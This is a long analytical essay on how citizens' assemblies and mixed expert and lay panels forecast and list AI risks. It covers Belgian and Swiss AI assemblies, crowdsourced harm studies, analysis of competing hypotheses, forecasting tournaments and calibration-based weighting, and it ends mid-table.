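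This matters for AI panels because the format of a question changes the spread of answers. A percentage can't exceed 100, but in the "1 in X" format, which the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried on the public, X can be any size. The best way to run a discussion may therefore depend on the question's format.

According to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, letting people revise their votes after seeing others' votes improves a group's choice, but makes it worse if they don't first vote independently. In an open meeting, many people hear several speakers before they commit to anything.

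### What two AI assemblies concluded

The Belgian government held its panel over three weekends between February and April 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU ministers. According to *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU*, which the Belgian presidency published in 2024, members first saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, in fields from health to defence, and experts then answered their questions. The organisers avoided an opening lecture because it would have framed the discussion. They also left out the technical workings of AI on the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological".

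One of the panel's central questions was how its members saw AI developing in Europe. They could have answered with forecasts, but they produced nine messages about what they wanted, such as that AI should help workers without replacing them. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Missions Publiques, one of the organising companies, calls the result a vision of what is and isn't desirable.

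The text contains one numerical forecast, which the panel credits to the International Monetary Fund, that AI will probably change the jobs of about 60% of workers and that 7% of jobs will disappear while others appear. The panel gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. The members added that specialists had no accurate forecast yet, and during the final vote one of them said the panel didn't know enough about the economy to make it a separate message.

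The organisers also gave the members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Scores run from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my professional life | 4.4 | 4.4 |

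The statement about employment is the closest to a forecast here, and agreement with it fell by half. Yet the same members wrote that AI could cause lower pay, rising unemployment and a shortage of money for social security. They may have expected governments to act on their advice, or taken "threat" to mean something more certain than a risk. No large effect on employment had appeared by late 2026, which fits the lower agreement, but it is too early to say whether the panel's judgement improved.

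The Swiss assembly's 40 members met over two weekends in November 2025 at the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals, none of which is a forecast. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses and a label for works made by humans.

The organisers collected forecasts before the assembly in a survey of 734 residents. Half thought AI would probably or certainly not create more jobs than it eliminated in Switzerland, 14% thought it would and 33% were unsure. About a third thought AI was likely to replace or deeply transform their own job within five years. These answers can be checked in 2030. The final report gives no second set of answers from the 40 members, which could have shown whether four days of evidence and discussion changed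 their forecasts and would have taken only a few minutes to collect on the last day.

### The briefing and the witnesses

In an assembly, members get information and talk at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changes their minds. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest and found that opinions changed more while jurors were taking in the evidence than during the formal discussion afterwards. In Buenos Aires, people received no evidence, yet one minute of talk made their answers much more accurate. Information can also improve accuracy without talk, as it did when lay people saw statistical evidence before predicting which studies would replicate.

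If much of the change comes from the briefing, the choice of witnesses matters a great deal. Everyone in an assembly hears the same few experts, whose influence is similar to that of the person at the centre of a centralised network. These experts can make the whole group's judgements more or less accurate, and averaging the members' views afterwards will not remove an error they all picked up from the same speaker.

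Both AI assemblies ended with a more favourable view of AI, while the audience at Soares's Harvard book talk ended more worried. The questions and audiences differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, in all three cases people moved in the direction one would guess from the list of speakers.

In Lausanne, the main introduction to AI came from a professor at the centre that organised, hosted and partly paid for the assembly. One of the resulting proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example. The members may have wanted this anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, more than any other kind of organisation. In the exit survey, members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people who learn about a subject mainly from one source will find it hard to notice what that source leaves out.

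The Belgian organisers took more care over framing and invited more speakers from universities, government and business. Their list of speakers and consulted experts includes two people from Microsoft and one from the technology industry's federation but no trade union, although the panel's first message was about work. A different list might have left the members more worried about jobs, but nobody knows which list would have informed them better.

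Neither assembly had a comparison group. A stronger design would split members at random between two sets of witnesses and ask everyone the same questions at the end. The size of the gap between the two groups' answers would show how much the witnesses affected the result.

### Is accuracy the point?

Many supporters of assemblies would say that accuracy is the wrong test. There is no correct answer to check later for questions such as how much risk a society should accept for faster medical research, or who should pay when AI replaces a job. People affected by a decision have a claim to take part in it, whether or not they are good forecasters. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, relies on this idea when it asks that decisions about AI draw on everyone they affect.

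In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further, arguing that inclusive groups also tend to make better decisions because they bring more ways of looking at a problem. Landemore reasons that nobody knows in advance which perspective will help with a future problem, so the safest way to have it represented is to include everyone or a random sample. This argument relies on Hong and Page's claim that diversity beats ability, and shares its weaknesses.

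Even Landemore separates prediction from problem solving. In work cited by Navajas and colleagues, she and Page argue that the best way to make a prediction is to collect and combine numbers, while to solve a problem people need to discuss it and exchange reasons. Assemblies are built for solving problems, so their advantage, if they have one, should appear in the quality of their proposals, which is much harder to score than a forecast.

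The philosopher Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy*, rejects the claim. Brennan argues that voters' errors are often systematic, so adding more voters doesn't cancel them, and that political discussion frequently makes people more partisan and more sure of themselves. On this view, no theorem can show that large groups decide well, because that depends on how real people behave. Brennan also thinks citizens have a right to competent decisions, which would limit how far a fair procedure can make up for a bad result.

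Brennan's argument is stronger against elections than against assemblies. Most voters have little reason to study an issue, while assembly members spend days on it, with facilitators who try to stop the loudest people from dominating. The Colorado groups became more extreme, but Fishkin's participants didn't. But Brennan is right that the question is empirical, and supporters of assemblies have mostly measured satisfaction, opinions and knowledge. In Lausanne, members rated their final report 10.4 out of 11, but that rating doesn't measure whether its proposals would work.

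Deciding how fast AI should develop takes both value judgements and forecasts. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that an assembly representing humanity's diversity, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the technology down. Such an assembly could reasonably decide how much danger is acceptable. But the right pace also depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive and how much a delay would help, and the assembly's members would have to get those estimates from others, as the Belgian panel did with its figures on jobs.

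## Do non-experts notice risks that experts miss?

Non-experts add to experts' lists of AI risks. Most of the risks they add come from daily life, such as unpredictable pay algorithms for delivery drivers, or grief when a company withdraws a chatbot that people had grown attached to. They seldom raise risks that take technical knowledge to imagine or that build up slowly across society. Several research teams have compared experts' and non-experts' lists, but there is little evidence on whether the risks non-experts add turn out to be serious.

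### One person is enough

One member of a forty-person panel can add a risk to the panel's list just by naming it. But even if that member knows something the others don't, their forecast hardly changes the panel's average and may not change its median at all.

Suppose each person has a chance *p* of naming a certain risk, and that people think of it independently of one another. One person fails to name it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* people fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the risk gets onto the list is therefore

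1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each expert has a 2% chance of naming a risk, a group of ten experts will name it 18% of the time. If people who work with the system every day each have a 10% chance, a group of thirty will name it 96% of the time, which would take 157 experts to match.

Experts do better under the formula when a risk takes technical knowledge to imagine. If the same thirty people each have a 0.1% chance of thinking of such a risk, they have a 3% chance of listing it, while ten experts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance. A panel with both groups has a 64% chance of listing both the everyday risk and the technical one, compared with 12% for the experts alone and 3% for the thirty alone.

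These figures are right only if people's knowledge is independent. Suppose a fault affects one workplace in ten, and everyone who works in an affected workplace knows about it. A group of thirty people from thirty different workplaces will list it 96% of the time, but thirty colleagues from the same workplace will list it only 10% of the time. An organiser should therefore recruit affected people from many places. The formula also works only if everyone who thinks of a risk mentions it, which is a reason to have people list risks privately before the group talks.

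### Crowds, stories and complaints

Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, measured how many more topics people raise as a group grows. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the potential of 745 algorithms from American public bodies to harm society and explained their ratings. One of the algorithms was a tool for choosing which factories to inspect. A computer model sorted the explanations into topics, which the researchers grouped into 21 broader ones. On average, one worker touched on 3 topics, two workers on 5 and five workers on 8.7, with each extra worker adding fewer new topics than the one before.

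Some of the additions were useful. For the factory tool, workers pointed out that if a factory closed unnecessarily, its employees could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer. But about two of the 8.7 topics record only whether a comment was positive, neutral or negative. Barnett and Diakopoulos also acknowledge that they may have measured the quantity of ideas rather than their quality.

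Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people to write stories instead. They recruited 156 residents of EU countries: 52 ordinary news consumers, 52 content creators, such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 information technology workers. Each wrote about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news five years in the future. The researchers discarded 20 off-topic stories and 17 that they suspected an AI had written, then identified the harms in the remaining 119.

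The stories contained 50 different harms, and only nine, including job losses and fake news, came up in all three groups. The 43 remaining technology workers named 30 of the 50, and together with the 35 news consumers they named 46. Only news consumers raised mental harm, for example from harassment with faked images, and only technology workers raised the loss of human control over AI.

Part of that gain comes from having more participants, since 78 technology workers would also have named more harms than 43 did. The researchers also counted some overlapping labels separately, such as "hacking" from the technology workers and "cybersecurity" from the news consumers. The participants had read an introduction that listed accuracy, attribution and bias as limitations of generative AI, and worries about the quality of the news then appeared in nearly every story. The introduction may therefore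 have prompted some of the harms they named, as a briefing can in a citizens' assembly.

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, surveyed 295 US residents recruited to vary in age and ethnicity. Participants imagined an AI like the chatbots of the time and a much more capable one five to ten years later. They chose a task that AI would change and described what could go wrong if the AI was misused or failed. Common worries about misuse included manipulation, misinformation and mental harm, each named by 12 to 13% of participants. The team compared the answers with a published expert framework and found some risks that the framework lacked, including distrust of institutions. One participant, for example, expected people to lose trust in medical professionals.

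Only 5.8% of participants named human extinction as a result of misuse, but one person is enough to add a risk to a list. At that rate, a group of thirty would have an 83% chance of including someone who named it. The group's estimate of the probability of extinction would be much less useful, given how far the public's answers fell when the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 575,000 posts about AI harms among 5.7 million on Reddit and sort them into 47 narrow categories. They compared these with the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published research. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight and missed three. They also included harms that the repository's categories don't describe, including grief over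 discontinued AI companions, unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and the extra work employees face when managers introduce AI too early.

Whether these harms are new depends on how broadly one reads the experts' categories. Unfair pay algorithms, for example, could fall under discrimination or worsening job quality, both of which the repository includes. But a list can cover every harm and still be too vague to use, so the extra detail is valuable even when the category isn't new. A company can do little about "psychological harm" in general, but it can warn users before it withdraws a chatbot and let them save their conversations.

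None of these four studies gave a group of AI experts the same task and the same amount of time as the non-experts. They mostly compared the non-experts with published literature, which took many people years to produce. Kieslich and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like test, but they selected their technology group by employment sector, so its members may not have known much about AI. So we can't use these studies to estimate how likely an individual expert is to name a risk, which is half of what the coverage formula needs.

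### What non-experts leave out

The clearest gap in what non-experts noticed is the environment. None of the 119 stories about the news mentioned AI's effects on the environment, such as those from its electricity use. This is partly because the instructions directed people towards the news, but Mun and colleagues set no such limit, and only 1.4% of their participants mentioned any environmental harm from misuse. At that rate, a group would need about 50 people for an even chance that at least one of them would list it. Participants in that study also said little about the working conditions of the people who label data for AI systems, which experts do discuss.

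Barnett and Diakopoulos compared their workers' comments with six ethical concerns about algorithms from earlier academic reviews. The workers raised biased data and, less specifically, unreliable evidence and unfair outcomes. They didn't mention that it can be hard to see how an algorithm reaches its results, that algorithms could cause large-scale social change, or that it can be hard to work out who is responsible for a mistake. This was partly because the workers saw only a short description of each algorithm and nobody asked them about responsibility.

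The categories missing from the Reddit posts included the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. The posts covered cyberattacks but not weapons development, and secretive companies but not the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a model. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. Someone can easily report that an AI agent deleted their files, but would find it much harder to trace a change in their own life to the concentration of power in a few companies.

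Better prompts may narrow the gap. *Anticipating Impacts* asked for a whole story. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) instead used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants write down a consequence, then the consequences of that consequence, and then a third layer. Its participants were young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from outside the US and Europe. Someone who begins with "more people use chatbots" might reach "power stations burn more gas" by the third layer, without having thought of AI as an environmental issue.

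Which non-experts take part also matters. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) had 106 Americans write stories about personal chatbots, and the effects people anticipated differed with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI. A panel of AI enthusiasts will probably miss some effects that sceptics would list, and vice versa.

### Do the added risks turn out to be real?

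The lists can be checked against harms that have happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports of alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 incidents from the database with two expert lists. The developers' list comes from risk warnings published with models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the researchers' list is the MIT repository. The table shows the share of each source that fell into five categories. Bias and technical failures make up the rest.

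| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. Lay people may be less likely to miss these risks, since manipulation and misinformation were among the most common worries in the *Particip-AI* survey. But the public's worries may match the incident database partly because both are shaped by the news, which the database relies on heavily.

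The percentages measure emphasis rather than coverage. Researchers devoted 17% of their entries to malicious use, so they had not missed it. Other work suggests that experts' lists already include most kinds of harm that are recorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that earlier research had already defined most of the harms in its set of generative AI incidents. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, applied a list of 14 harms to cases from the AI Incident Database to show that the categories were useful in practice. They had asked 400 students about those harms, but the list came from published research, so a good fit would be evidence of the researchers' foresight rather than the students'.

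Incident databases are also a poor place to look for the kinds of harm that non-experts tend to add. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that incident reports favour sudden, newsworthy events over harms that are private or build up slowly. Under-reporting is common enough that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the databases' totals as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even though they include some incidents that don't meet the databases' own definitions.

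Classification can also hide harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, records only the first level at which each harm occurred. If a faulty hiring tool rejects one applicant and later distorts a whole job market, the incident counts only as a faulty output, and someone who predicted the wider effect would get no credit. A matching incident can therefore show that a listed risk was real, but the lack of one is little evidence that it wasn't.

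Some of the non-experts' additions don't need to be checked against a database, because they report harm rather than predict it. About 8,500 of the Reddit posts concerned grief over AI companions, and the writers were describing their own distress. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model, and in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Other posts expressed fears. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist, deleted the conversations and was terrified that they would leak anyway. The anxiety was real, but the post isn't evidence that a leak was likely. Rowe and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether such worries are early signs of real harm.

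None of the studies checked whether the risks raised only by non-experts later materialized. The news stories from 2023 would suit such a check because they are set in 2028. Researchers could compare each predicted harm with later events without knowing which group had predicted it.

### Sorting a long list

Long lists take time to check, and many entries aren't useful. Barnett and Diakopoulos filtered out a third of their workers' explanations. Rowe and colleagues checked a sample of the posts their language model had selected and found that 30% weren't about AI harms. The most common category, user frustration, applied to 45% of posts, and much of it consisted of complaints about problems a company could fix with ordinary product updates.

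A made-up example shows the trade-off between finding more serious risks and spending more time on assessment. Suppose 20 serious harms will emerge over the next decade. Ten experts list 15 risks, 12 of which will prove serious. Thirty affected people add 60 more, five of which will prove serious. Assessing each risk properly takes two hours. Instead of properly assessing all 60 additions, a small team could first spend ten minutes on each, keeping four of the five serious ones and 11 of the other 55.

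| Panel | Risks to assess | Serious ones among them | Coverage | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 15 | 12 | 60% | 30 hours |
| Both groups, no screening | 75 | 17 | 85% | 150 hours |
| Both groups, with screening | 30 | 16 | 80% | 70 hours |

Screening more than halves the work and loses one serious risk. In practice, the result depends on how the screeners decide what to drop.

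Barnett and Diakopoulos screened explanations for clarity. Each had to make sense and say why the worker had chosen the rating, so a bare "it depends" didn't count. Two people applied these rules to samples until they mostly agreed, and a computer model trained on 2,000 hand-labelled examples then applied them to the rest. Because nobody has to find the risk plausible, this kind of screening is fairly unlikely to exclude unusual ideas, although it penalises people who write badly.

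Screening by popularity is riskier. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to reduce the posts to 1.6 million short descriptions of harms, merge these into about 43,000, and build categories from the 20,000 that appeared in the most posts. They found that some posts discussed topics missing from the final list, but too few for those topics to get their own categories. This method is reasonable for tracking common complaints, but for listing risks it has the same problem as averaging, because it first drops the risks that only one person has noticed.

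Experts can also do the screening, as in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, where 272 specialists rated 24 risks. Experts know which risks are technically possible, but they may dismiss a risk because they have never come across it, which is why the panel needed outsiders. The rating scale can also make risks hard to classify. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss was too big to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic". Grief over a chatbot would be even harder to place on the scale.

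Whoever screens the suggested risks should judge each risk's severity separately from its likelihood, and estimate probabilities only once the list is settled, because describing a risk in detail tends to make it seem more likely. They should also keep the rejected entries with a short reason for each, so that the people who suggested them can object.

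## Which procedures help a mixed group use what its experts know?

The procedures with the best evidence are short training in probability, discussion in teams, and weighting each person's forecasts by how well they answer test questions. Structured analytic techniques, which many intelligence agencies teach their staff, did not improve accuracy in the main controlled test.

Lay participants can make a group's average forecast less accurate even if they don't sway the experts. Suppose ten experts have a typical error of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, and thirty lay participants have a typical error of 3, with a correlation of 0.3. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the experts' average has an expected squared error of 0.55, while the average of all forty people has 1.67, about three times as much. An organiser who averaged each group separately and gave the lay average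 a weight of 16% would get 0.46, which beats the experts alone. The harm in this example comes from weighting everyone equally, but in practice the organiser has to find better weights without knowing anyone's typical error.

Experts can also fail to pass on what they know. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave members of student groups partly different facts about candidates for student president. The groups mostly discussed the facts that everyone had, and often did not choose the best candidate. An engineer on a mixed panel may likewise never mention something that only engineers know.

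### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Structured analytic techniques spread after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, which people blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2004 US law made them compulsory in intelligence work. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed to stop analysts from favouring evidence for what they already believe. It has eight steps:

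1. List all the hypotheses, only one of which can be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, rate how well the two fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero counts as the most likely.
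6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

Step 5 can favor the hypothesis with less support because it adds up only the negative ratings. Suppose hypothesis A has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, while hypothesis B has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. A has far more support, but its total is −2 and B's is −1, so the analyst has to call B more likely. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, suggest that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. One awkward fact seldom refutes a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" in the way that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white".

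*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reported that structured analytic techniques had received little systematic evaluation. Yet a guide to one of them, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used the method, while the rest worked as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and had 12 clues, such as his languages and whether he had a job. If the clues are independent, the third tribe, the Conda, is the most likely, with a probability of 46%.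 Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work, so the two papers count as one test.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 clues | 92% | 68% |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% (of the 16 the researchers could check) |
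| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Picked the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

A random guess would have been right 25% of the time. ACH made the analysts more thorough, and they were also much better at rating which clues were useful, but their answers did not improve. One reason may be that ACH has no step for base rates. From the clues alone, the Acanda are slightly more likely than the Conda, at 36% to 33%. With the population shares included, the Acanda are the least likely tribe, at 8%.

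With only 50 analysts, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The scenario also supplied every hypothesis and clue, and ACH might help more with coming up with those. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messy one.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, argue that many structured analytic techniques can replace one bias with its opposite. A warning against overconfidence, for example, helps only overconfident people. Someone who says 70% about things that happen 90% of the time will do worse after hearing it. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that analysts' strategic forecasts tended to be underconfident.

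Chang and colleagues also argue that the techniques add noise, meaning random variation in judgement. ACH doesn't define "consistent", for example, so one analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. In the experiment, only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the clues. This result fits the argument, though Mandel co-wrote both the critique and the experiment.

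Two earlier studies are closer to the case of a mixed panel. Lehner and colleagues (2008) studied 24 people and found that ACH reduced bias in those with no analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. Convertino and colleagues (2008) gave a group version of ACH to nine teams of three students. Teams whose members started with similar beliefs showed more bias than mixed teams. Outsiders may therefore gain more from a fixed procedure than experts do, and a varied group may gain more than a uniform one, but both studies were too small to establish either point.

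Defenders of structured techniques base their case less on accuracy. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that the main value of these techniques is reasoning that other people can follow and review later. This could help a mixed panel, where a nurse could see which piece of evidence an engineer's conclusion depends on. However, more than a third of the ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, so those tables would have misled anyone who checked them.

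*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that analysts align forecasting methods and structured techniques more closely. For example, a panel could keep the lists of hypotheses and evidence from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) but replace step 5 with probability estimates.

### Correcting the numbers

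Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100%. If someone gives four exclusive outcomes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the organiser subtracts five points from each. This reduced the analysts' average error, measured as the distance from the correct probability, from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging all 50 corrected answers reduced it to 0.09, a total cut of 61%.

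Most of that gain came from removing impossible answers. The same correction helped random numbers by about as much, reducing their error from 0.33 to 0.21. An analyst who knew nothing and wrote 25% for each tribe would have had an error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's even after the correction. The average of all 50 analysts' answers had an error below 0.135, so the group knew something that few of its members could express alone. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people.

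### Training and teams

The Good Judgment Project, the team behind the superforecasters, randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some took a 45-minute course in probability that covered base rates, common biases and how to extend a trend. It also taught them to average the estimates of existing models, polls and expert panels, which gives non-experts a direct way to use what experts know. Others learned to build scenarios with decision trees. In the first year, both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more.

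The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on the tournament's scale of 0 to 2, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
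| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8 or 9%, and the benefit lasted a season of eight to ten months. Untrained teams' errors were 17 to 38% lower than those of untrained people working alone. The gap was largest in the last week, after team members had had time to share news and argue.

In the first year, forecasters who saw the spread of other people's forecasts but couldn't talk to them did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts and worse than teams. People who commented more within their team were more accurate. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* reports that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. The findings about commenting and team behaviour are only correlations, and keen forecasters may simply talk more.

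The superforecasters' scores don't show how much grouping top performers helps, because no equally good forecasters worked outside the elite teams. The superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* casts some doubt on the other gains too. When this re-analysis estimated each person's underlying ability and controlled for other differences in how people took part, the effects of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers and colleagues had already found that their effects survived controls for when people first forecast and how often they updated, so the disagreement depends on the statistical model. An organiser should probably expect smaller gains than the table suggests, especially on a panel where everyone answers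 the same questions on the same day.

The scores in the table are also for individuals, while a panel usually reports a median or mean. Teamwork can make members' errors more alike, so averaging would cancel less of the error. Training also can't supply missing information. In 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

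Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, split the gains from training, teams and grouping into less bias, less noise and better use of information. Less noise was consistently part of the gain from each. Training may therefore make outsiders' estimates steadier, and so less harmful to the average, without teaching them much about the subject.

### Weighting people by test results

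Weighting the panellists' forecasts addresses the dilution problem directly. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that sets the weights before any forecast comes true. The organiser adds test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the panellists don't. For each question, a panellist gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the panellist is well calibrated, the true answers fall into these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

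If *sᵢ* is the share of answers that actually fell into band *i* and *pᵢ* is the ideal share, the gap between them is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would show a gap at least this large by chance. With *N* test questions, the organiser calculates it by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The scores below are for 20 questions.

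| Answers in each band | Answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.0001 |

Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the person's ranges are, and gives no weight to anyone below a cut-off. A lay participant who admits ignorance by giving wide ranges therefore gets a small weight, while an overconfident professor may get none. The method needs enough questions to tell people apart, and organisers typically use ten or more. With only four questions and one answer in each band, the last person in the table would score 0.25.

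Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the weighted panel. It beat an equally weighted panel in 26 of the studies. However, Cooke was evaluating his own method, and a simple median might have done better than equal weights.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, propose a simpler method of ranking people by their accuracy on several recent questions and averaging the forecasts of the top five. The method worked well in a wide range of conditions, both in simulations and in 90 existing data sets. In the forty-person example, five experts would have an expected squared error of 0.60. If the top five mistakenly included two lay participants, the error would be 1.18, still lower than the 1.67 from averaging all forty people.

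But a select crowd can leave out useful people. In the earlier example of a panel of 100, where newcomers were only 1.5 times as inaccurate as experts and made different errors, the best mix had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.60 for five experts.

Budescu and Chen (2015) use a measure better suited to a mixed panel, a contribution score equal to the change in the group's accuracy when one person is left out. People who improve the group get weights in proportion to their scores, and the rest get none. For the three people who said 8, 9 and 15 when the truth was 10, leaving out the person who said 15 raises the group's squared error from 0.44 to 2.25, a contribution of 1.81. The person who said 9 contributes the same amount, despite being much closer to the truth. A ranking by individual accuracy would drop the 15 first. In Budescu and Chen's tests, on current events and European economic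 forecasts, contribution weights beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy.

A median limits the harm from a few wild answers, so these methods improve on it most when much of the panel errs in the same direction and past scores identify the people who don't. Identifying them takes more than one question. If one forecaster's Brier score is on average 0.05 better than another's, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, it takes about 100 questions before the gap is twice its standard error. Larger differences show up sooner. In their study of 743 of the project's forecasters, Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst after 25 questions had closed. The forecasters had attempted about 15 of those on average. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

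### When few questions can be scored

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend starting with thousands of forecasters and more than 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. No AI risk panel is likely to reach that scale. They also list other signs of skill, roughly from strongest to weakest: agreement with the group's consensus, behaviour such as updating often, scores on psychological tests, and expertise as shown by knowledge tests or a CV. The tests help only a little. Among the project's forecasters, intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of about 0.22 with accuracy, so each explains roughly 5% of the variation. Those forecasters were unusually able and well informed, so the tests might predict accuracy better on a panel that included the general public.

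Agreement with the consensus is a risky measure of skill on a mixed panel. If four researchers give an event a 10% chance and a nurse gives it 60%, the mean forecast is 20%. The nurse's squared distance from it is 0.16 and each researcher's is 0.01, so the nurse looks like the worst forecaster. If the event happens, the nurse's Brier score is 0.16 and each researcher's is 0.81, where lower is better. Selecting panelists by agreement would then have removed the most accurate one.

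| Procedure | Gain in tests | Cost | Scored questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | No clear gain | Half a day of training | None |
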